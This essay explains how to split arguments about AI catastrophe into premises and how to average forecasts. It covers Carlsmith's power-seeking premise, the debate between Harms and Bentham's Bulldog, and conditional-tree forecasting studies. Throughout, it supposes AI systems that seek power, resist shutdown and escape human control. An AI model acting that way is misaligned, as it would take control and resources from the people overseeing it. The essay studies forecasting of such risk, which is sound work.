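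Froolow then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%. Froolow converted the products to odds, took their geometric mean (the *n*th root of *n* numbers multiplied together), and converted the result back to a probability, which was 1.6%. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 products was again about 9.7%.

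The two averages respond differently to the number of steps. If two uncertain factors X and Y are independent, then

mean of XY = (mean of X) × (mean of Y)

The mean of the product therefore depends only on the mean of each factor, however uncertain the factors are. Geometric means multiply in the same way, but a geometric mean is lower than the ordinary mean whenever the numbers vary. Each uncertain factor therefore widens the gap between the product's geometric mean and its higher ordinary mean.

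Suppose the mean probability of an event is 5%, no matter how many equal factors it is split into, and each factor is equally likely to be 60% above or below its own mean.

| Number of factors | Mean of the product | Geometric mean of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 5% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 5% | 1.3% |

Someone who reports the geometric mean would see the estimate triple after merging six premises into one, although the mean never changed.

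The ordinary mean is the right average for the probability of a single event. If a fair coin decides whether the risk is 1% or 49%, the chance of catastrophe is 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Commenters on Froolow's analysis made this objection, and one showed that the 1.6% conflicts with Froolow's own results. About 7.6% of the products were above 35%. If that means we have a 7.6% chance of living in a world with a risk above 35%, this possibility alone adds at least 2.7 percentage points to the total risk.

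Froolow replied that the spread matters more than any single average, which is a fair point for some decisions. A homeowner who knows that the house has either safe or very dangerous wiring should find out which, and an average risk of fire would hide the need to check, although the spread doesn't lower the probability of a fire.

Froolow's analysis also includes a small test of merging, which multiplied each person's answers within each of two pairs of steps, leaving four factors. Very low products became less common, but the geometric mean hardly changed. This is mathematically expected, because multiplying the answers keeps all the uncertainty of the original steps. In the table above, the geometric mean rises with merging only because a merged factor is no more uncertain than each of the factors it replaces.

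A few very low answers also greatly lowered the geometric mean, which rose from 1.6% to about 7% when Froolow removed the most extreme ones.

Picking each answer from a different person also ignores the correlations between one person's answers, which makes a large difference among Carlsmith's reviewers. Excluding Soares and the superforecasters, nine of them gave figures for all six premises. Multiplying each reviewer's six figures and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2%. Averaging the reviewers' answers to each premise first and then multiplying, which is equivalent to mixing the answers at random, gives 5.6%.

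## Proposed rules for how finely to split the argument

People debating Carlsmith's estimate and similar ones have proposed several rules for how many premises an argument for AI catastrophe should have. These rules lead to different treatments of the power premise.

### Separate premises for separate doubts

In his replies in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith says that a list of premises should bring out an argument's "true conjunctiveness" and no more. His example is a prediction that, next New Year's Day, lightning will hit you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Almost nothing connects these events, so the right method is to estimate the probability of each and multiply. A very specific forecast of how some technology will develop over five years is also conjunctive, though less obviously.

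Carlsmith thinks the argument for AI catastrophe has at least two stages, because AI has to arrive and everyone has to die as a result. He regards three premises as close to the minimum: advanced AI arrives by 2070, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. He separates them because sensible people can have largely unrelated doubts about each.

Under Carlsmith's rule, the individual drives mostly shouldn't be separate premises, because the reasons to doubt one are largely reasons to doubt the others. But Thorstad's three claims about usefulness, pursuit and catastrophic pursuit should stay separate, since a person can accept the first and doubt the last.

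Carlsmith's advice to turn common causes into premises applies here too. In the Trump case, his example of such a premise is that Trump is a really effective campaigner. For the power premise, a natural candidate is that the most capable systems will have open-ended goals. Suppose this is 40% likely, and that catastrophic pursuit is 75% likely if it is true and 10% likely if it is false. Then

0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.30 + 0.06 = 36%

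This matches the figure for catastrophic pursuit in the earlier three-part example, but here it is easier to see which estimate new evidence should change. If research showed that training usually produces limited goals, the person might lower the 40% to 20%, and the total would fall to 23%.

The weakness of Carlsmith's rule is that it depends on what he calls "discriminating taste", so people can accept the same principle and still disagree about how to apply it. Soares, for example, agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive, but thought Carlsmith had treated survival as disjunctive when it is really conjunctive.

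Carlsmith also offered Soares a much shorter argument with two premises, that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 and that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are right about how likely catastrophe would then be. If there is a 65% chance of arrival and a 20% chance that MIRI is right to expect catastrophe with, say, 90% probability, the risk is about 12%. With the same figures for arrival and catastrophe, anyone whose total is 5% can give at most about a 9% chance that MIRI is right. This is useful for testing whether a low estimate is too confident. But the argument leaves no place to record evidence about AI itself, which is the danger of very short arguments that Carlsmith had warned about in his report.

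### Arguments for a good outcome

Soares proposed his three-condition argument for survival (50% × 75% × 60% = 22.5%) because he worried that Carlsmith's final figure depended on "which side gets the conjunctions".

Carlsmith doubted that survival needs all three conditions, and was also unsure what it means to put a probability on needing them. It seemed to be a probability about what his own probability should be, and he dislikes estimates of that kind. One can avoid this difficulty by estimating an ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely survival is if at least one of the conditions fails.

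The same method works for the power premise. Here is an invented argument that AI systems will *not* pursue power to a catastrophic degree:

- Training gives the most capable systems limited goals or strong restraints (80%).
- The restraints hold as the systems become more capable (75%).
- No developer deploys an exception (70%).

The product is 42%, which seems to leave a 58% chance of catastrophic pursuit. But the 36% from the three-part example implies a 64% chance that no system goes that far. The two arguments are consistent only if the systems show restraint in about 38% of the cases where at least one condition fails.

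That is hard to believe if the last condition is the one that fails, because a developer who deploys an unrestrained system has probably deployed one that will seek power on a large scale. So the person was probably thinking of typical systems when estimating 36%, and of every system when writing the argument for restraint. The power premise requires only that *some* systems seek power, so the 36% is probably too low.

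Lifland proposed a related change, which was to ask how humanity could reach a safe state. He compared such states to "win conditions" in strategy board games, positions from which players are fairly sure of winning. For example, the leading developers might agree to slow down while safe AI systems help stop dangerous ones. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to think about one system or group of systems, which makes it hard to account for how many developers could each make a mistake.

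Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a nearly ideal future would involve many things outside his report, such as people misusing AI systems that work as intended. But he agreed that it matters whether humanity reaches a state where nobody deploys systems that disempower it. Lifland answered that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable.

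In the yearly survival example from Harms, a 1% annual risk grows to 63% over a century. If humanity reaches a safe state after 20 years and the risk then disappears, the chance of catastrophe is 18%. If it has an even chance of reaching that state, the figure is about 41%. An estimate that covers many decades should therefore include the chance of reaching a safe state, either as a premise or in the reasoning behind one.

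For the power premise, Lifland's approach means asking whether humanity will reach a point where nobody deploys a power-seeking system. That is much harder to achieve than one project building a safe system, so this framing will usually make the premise seem more likely.

### Five stages or two

The dispute over the five-stage estimate by Bentham's Bulldog shows how two people can each split an argument in a way that favours their own conclusion. He reached 2.6% by multiplying the probabilities that the systems are built (90%), ordinary training fails (30%), better methods also fail (30%), the systems aren't shut down (40%) and they are able to win (80%).

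Harms thought Bentham's Bulldog had committed the multiple-stage fallacy, although Bentham's Bulldog had made each figure conditional on the earlier stages. He had also contrasted his case with Silver's, arguing that Trump was very likely to pass the remaining stages once he had passed three, whereas misaligned AI and a lack of warning signs would still not guarantee that everyone dies.

In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms replied that the reasons for an estimate must also be consistent with its stated condition. One reason Bentham's Bulldog gave for expecting better methods to work was that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good behaviour, can shape AI systems' drives. But that stage already assumes that such training has failed, so the same reason lowers the estimate twice.

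A commenter objected that Bentham's Bulldog had used the name of one training technique to mean all of today's ordinary alignment methods. Harms accepted that this might undermine much of his criticism of the second stage. The double counting remains, though, because if the second stage covers all ordinary methods, there are even fewer reasons left for optimism about the third.

Harms suggested merging the two stages into one, with a 91% chance that some alignment method works. This leaves the product unchanged, because 30% × 30% is 9%, but someone who finds 70% reasonable for each method might hesitate to say that alignment is 91% likely to succeed. If that hesitation comes from noticing the shared evidence, the third stage should have a higher chance of failure. Raising it from 30% to 60% would double the total to 5.2%.

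He then did the opposite with the shutdown stage, splitting it into five steps. For a shutdown to save humanity, he said, the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He quoted a remark by Bentham's Bulldog that five steps with an 80% chance each have only about a one-in-three chance of all happening, and called the 60% figure "insanely overconfident". With a one-in-three chance of a successful shutdown, the total would rise from 2.6% to 4.4%.

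This applies the method that Harms criticises to survival. If the five steps average 90%, their product is about 60%, and averages of 80% and 90% are hard to tell apart by intuition. The steps are also connected, since people who have just defeated a dangerous AI would be more willing to ban it. The list is useful mainly because it draws attention to the permanent ban, which is easy to overlook when judging the stage as a whole.

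Harms recommends splitting the argument into two stages instead of five: whether people build superintelligent AI, which a warning might prevent, and whether things turn out well if they do. By Bentham's Bulldog's figures, there is about an 85% chance that people build such systems and don't shut them down, and about a 3% chance of catastrophe if that happens. The product is still 2.6%, but this split makes the 3% explicit. Harms thinks anyone who puts the risk below 5%, given that superintelligent AI exists, is overconfident or uninformed.

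He also objected to counting a ban as a reason to doubt the book that Bentham's Bulldog was reviewing, because the book is about what happens if people build these systems. Leaving out the first and fourth stages gives 30% × 30% × 80%, or 7.2%, which is a better figure to compare with the book's thesis. People need to agree on the question before they can choose the right premises.

The five stages also omit some routes to disaster. Bentham's Bulldog gave a separate figure of about 8% for AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as through misuse. Harms added that one power-hungry system could cause disaster even if the vast majority were safe, and that people might gradually lose out to AI without open conflict. The case of a single power-hungry system is the most relevant to the power premise. Both alignment stages lead readers to think about AI systems in general,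 when the question is whether every dangerous exception can be prevented.

### Choosing questions by how much the answer matters

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure which questions are worth asking. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimates.

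A conditional tree is a diagram that branches on whether each event happens. It includes the risk that remains when an event doesn't happen, so its branches add up to the whole probability of catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith's product is only a lower bound. The tree can include any event that is informative about catastrophe, even if catastrophe doesn't require it.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much someone expects an answer to improve their knowledge of the outcome. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write it as

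value = H(*p*) − *q* × H(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*) × H(*p*₀)

Here *p* is the present probability of the outcome, *q* is the chance that the answer is yes, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities of the outcome after a yes and after a no. H measures uncertainty:

H(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂ (1 − *x*)

It is 1 when *x* is 50% and 0 when *x* is 0% or 100%. A question therefore has little value if its answer is almost certain, or if neither answer would change the estimate much.

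This formula can show where to split the power premise. For the person who gave Thorstad's three claims 90%, 80% and 50%, catastrophic pursuit has a probability of 36% and an uncertainty of 0.94. If catastrophic pursuit requires the first two claims to be true, finding out whether power is useful would remove about 7% of that uncertainty, and then finding out whether the systems pursue power would remove another 16%. The remaining 76% or so concerns how far they would go. This person loses little by merging the first two claims and should focus on splitting the third.

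Someone with different probabilities would need a different split. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which compares people worried about AI with sceptics, finds that the most informative questions tended to be about alignment for the worried group, and about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking for the sceptics. A list of premises that helps one group find its main uncertainty may therefore be of little use to the other.

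In their main survey, McCaslin and colleagues asked a question close to the power premise: whether, by 2050, developers would have to try to disable or destroy an AI system worth more than $5 million because it had sought power, for instance by taking significant resources or hacking. This table compares that event with three others. The "change" columns give the average factor by which each person's estimate of extinction risk would change if the event happened.

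| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: change | Experts: chance | Experts: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers try to stop a costly power-seeking AI by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |
| AI systems deny many people money, votes, movement or other basic access by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 37% | 1.9 |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the world responds badly | 6% | 23 | Not asked | Not asked |
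| By 2070, spending on AI is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 38% | 1.3 | 19% | 4.2 |

The experts' average estimate of extinction risk began at about 17%. Their answers imply that it would rise to roughly 24% if developers had to stop a power-seeking system, and fall to about 10% if they never had to. The superforecasters' estimate began at only 0.25%, so even multiplying it by 2.4 would leave it below 1%.

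The rankings are very uncertain. Only five experts answered the question about power-seeking, and none of the differences in value between questions was statistically significant. The factor of 13 comes largely from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their risk estimate a hundredfold if it happened.

A warning can also affect two premises in opposite directions. A commenter on the study's online summary asked why the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems had denied people basic access, since such an event might push governments to act. The researchers replied that the sample was tiny and that, in another study, worried participants would have *lowered* their estimates after a series of escalating warnings. A harmful case of power-seeking would support the power premise, but it might also reduce the chance that later systems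 escape control, in which case someone who updates only the power premise will overestimate the risk.

McCaslin and colleagues also ran something close to a comparison of whole and split estimates. Seven of the superforecasters later gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of four events, along with the extinction risk in each. These answers implied an average risk of 0.94%, nearly four times the earlier 0.25%. Five of the seven had not changed their minds, but one had moved from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%.

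This did not test splitting alone, because at least half a year had passed and AI had advanced. The two changes also can't account for the whole increase, since they would raise the group's average only to about 0.8%. The rest probably comes from the researchers averaging the probabilities of the scenarios and the risks within them separately before multiplying, which can change the result as it did for Carlsmith's reviewers.

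Conditional trees share a weakness with lists of premises, because forecasters only *suppose* that each event has happened. The students in the election experiment by Zhao and colleagues adjusted far too little when they supposed a result, and the superforecasters may have done the same. Some of the questions resolve in 2030, when we can compare how much people predicted they would change their estimates with how much they do.

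Good questions are also hard to find. Dai and colleagues asked eight AI models to propose questions whose answers would change the odds on 293 prediction-market questions, then checked how far the market prices moved. Even the best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. Newer models may do better, since scores closely tracked general ability. But this method works only when prices respond quickly to the answer, so it can't be used for a question about extinction by 2100.

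### A worked check

None of these methods removes the need for judgment, but they can be combined to check a figure for the power premise. Take Carlsmith's version, that some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage, given his first three premises. An invented estimator first writes down 60% for the whole premise, before thinking about its parts. The same person then gives these conditional probabilities:

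- Someone deploys a system that would seek power if it had the chance (90%).
- At least one such system gets a chance and makes a serious attempt (70%).
- An attempt causes over $1 trillion of damage before anyone contains it (50%).

The product is 31.5%, about half of the first figure. The estimator now looks for missing routes and finds one. The third part concerns a single attempt, but Carlsmith's premise covers the combined damage from many. If contained attempts still have a 20% chance of causing $1 trillion in combined damage, the third figure rises to 60% and the product to about 38%.

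That leaves a gap of 22 percentage points. Reluctance to give high probabilities explains little of it. Correcting every judgment for the one-fifth pull toward 50% moves the two estimates to about 62% and 42%, still 20 points apart. The next step is to check which part could close the gap by itself.

| Part | Present figure | Total if this part were certain | Figure needed for a total of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
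| Someone deploys such a system | 90% | 42% | Impossible |
| A system makes a serious attempt | 70% | 54% | Impossible |
| The damage passes $1 trillion | 60% | 63% | 95% |

Only the third part can explain the whole gap by itself. To keep the original 60% without changing the other two figures, the estimator would have to raise the third to about 95%, which means believing that serious attempts almost always lead to a trillion dollars of damage. They realise that they had pictured a system too capable for anyone to stop. Some attempts would come from weaker systems, so 95% is too high. But later attempts would come from stronger ones, so they raise the third figure from 60% to 70%, which brings the new total to 44%.

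Both estimates describe the same event, so Carlsmith's later probabilities don't need to change. With his first two premises counted as true and his original figures for the others, the risk of catastrophe is 9.1% if the power premise has a probability of 60%, 5.7% at 38%, and 6.7% at 44%. If there had been good evidence that people can rarely contain such systems, the estimator should instead have kept the whole estimate near 60% and corrected the parts.

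Two people can use the same parts to find out where they disagree. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* describes putting one's own probabilities into another person's decomposition to see the resulting estimate. Suppose a second estimator also starts at 60% for the whole premise, but gives the three parts 95%, 90% and 70%, which multiply to 60%. The first estimator is now at 44%, and raising only the chance of a serious attempt from 70% to 90% would bring that figure to 57%. The two mostly disagree about whether AI systems would try to seize power when they had the chance, although they started with the same estimate for the whole premise.
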